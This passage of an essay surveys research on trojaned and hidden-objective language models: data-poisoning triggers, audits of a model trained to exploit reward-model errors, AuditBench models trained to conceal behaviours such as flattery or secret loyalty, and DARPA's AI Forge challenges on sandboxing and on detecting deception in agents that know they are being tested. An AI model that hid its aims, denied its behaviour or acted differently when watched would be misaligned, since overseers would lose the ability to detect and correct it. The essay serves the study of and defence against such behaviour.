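The main trojan in the study made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than pursuing a hidden aim. The results also don't show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for the largest commercial models. But DARPA treats the threat as serious enough to affect research priorities. It thinks guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale data is probably intractable, so it asks for ways to limit how much a small set of documents can influence a model, and for tests that detect a trojan's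 effects when nobody can find the poisoned documents.

### Auditing models for hidden objectives

Recent alignment audits use planted behaviors broader than TrojAI's. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in its training, including by exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, did not find it.

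Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because one model can't show which auditing methods work in general. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned from chats that demonstrated the behavior, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had shown it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to the behavior, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

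An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in every row after the first it also had one more tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
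| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used another language model to write many varied prompts. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined or changed a model's internal activity helped with some models, especially those trained on documents, but none worked as well overall as the best prompting tools.

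Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The raw-text tool succeeded in 87 and 83 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58 percent, so its rate on the models trained on demonstrations must have been only about 31 percent. This is probably because the models trained on documents had read descriptions of their behavior and could repeat them when continuing a text. A model that developed an aim by itself might have no such description to repeat.

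Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator agent. In some cases, the agent rarely used the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. TrojAI's detectors avoided this problem because they only had to output a probability.

However, AuditBench's success rates do not measure false alarms. Every model in the set has a hidden behavior, and an audit still counts as a success if nine guesses are wrong and the tenth is right. Alignment audits also need to be tested on clean models, like those in TrojAI's tests, before developers can act on what the audits find.

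### Are planted behaviors good practice cases?

Planting behaviors is useful because researchers then know what a detection method should find and can count what it misses. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the training method, and see whether detection still works. If an audit of a naturally trained model finds nothing, the model may be safe or the audit may have failed.

Critics object that planted behaviors are too easy to find. For example, TrojAI's early language models had memorized their trigger phrases. Training a model for one narrow purpose can also leave traces in its internal activity that reveal the purpose even when it processes unrelated text.

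Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that artificial training can also make a behavior harder to find. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular behavior so they can study it. They argue that such a model should also keep its general abilities and write and process text much as it did before this training.

Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that an earlier team had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. On average, the models kept only 86 percent of the original model's score for chat quality. They scored 47 percent on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, where 100 percent would mean that a judge could not distinguish it from the original model's. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by retraining the models with a method that compares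 preferred and rejected answers.

They then tested interpretability tools on both versions. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model's internal activity points toward partway through its calculations. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A poor result may therefore come partly from the test model, although these correlations do not prove that the damage caused the tool to fail.

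Wang and colleagues also suggest averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weight = (1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × trained weight.

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.60 in the trained model, a *q* of 0.7 sets it to 0.57. A lower *q* preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behavior, so researchers need a value that keeps enough of both.

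Better training answers part of the objection, and so does varying the training method, as AuditBench does. But neither can show that an aim that arose on its own would look like a planted one inside a model. Finding planted behaviors is therefore limited evidence that a method would find hidden aims that nobody planted. Failing to find planted behaviors is more informative, because a method that misses a behavior planted for the test is unlikely to be reliable against one that nobody designed.

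### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The reason given in AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. LawAI, which studies law and AI, judged that the plan's proposals in this area seemed useful for the security of advanced AI.

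The result was AI Forge, on which DARPA and the National Science Foundation work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. Its list of research challenges followed in June.

Several of the challenges are alignment problems, although they are not called that. One is to build models that recognize when they are uncertain and stop to ask for guidance. Another is to build secure "sandboxes" that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that its learned goals may differ from its operator's. A third is to develop tests for deception and changes in goals in agents that recognize when they are being tested. Like AIQ, this third challenge involves predicting performance, but with the added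 difficulty that the system may behave differently because someone is measuring it.

AI Forge is still at an early stage. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page from the company that runs the program's website, 129 institutions are participating, but there are no active projects or published results. Each project is to last 12 months, and the first round limited budgets to $1.5 million. The projects are expected to release their work under open-source licenses.

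The first round has closed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists AI assurance as a fourth research area for the second round. The new challenges also include controlling AI systems that carry out research and development autonomously.

Marge (2026), the program manager, argues in *Frontier AI for National Security* that commercial AI is built for speed and usefulness and that the market won't solve the military's problems by itself. This argument is plausible for needs such as keeping classified information separate or certifying a system for combat. It is less convincing for hidden aims, since Anthropic staff worked on the sleeper-agent, hidden-objective and AuditBench studies.

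### Safety research or military capability?

One objection to this work is that it mainly helps armies use AI. The Action Plan partly supports this view, because it presents better understanding and control of AI as a way to use it more fully in national security. DARPA likewise says it wants to support American "AI dominance". A targeting system that follows orders reliably and isn't fooled by adversarial stickers is safer for its operators, but it is also a more effective weapon, and aligning it with its operators' intentions does not ensure that those intentions are good.

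Supporters can reply that armed forces are already adopting AI, and that an unreliable weapon endangers civilians as well as soldiers. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. Many of the results are also useful outside the military. Hospitals can use a method for finding trojans in downloaded models, and anyone can use TrojAI's public datasets.

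The strength of this reply depends on the kind of research. Trojan detection and tests for deception can give people a reason not to deploy a system, so they may restrain military use as well as support it. Work on keeping a system effective under attack does more to extend its use.

The two goals can also conflict directly. One AI Forge challenge concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after deployment as it receives new data. An enemy can therefore keep trying to poison the model, and the results of tests run before deployment may not apply to the model in use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make continual learning secure rather than to determine whether the military should use it.
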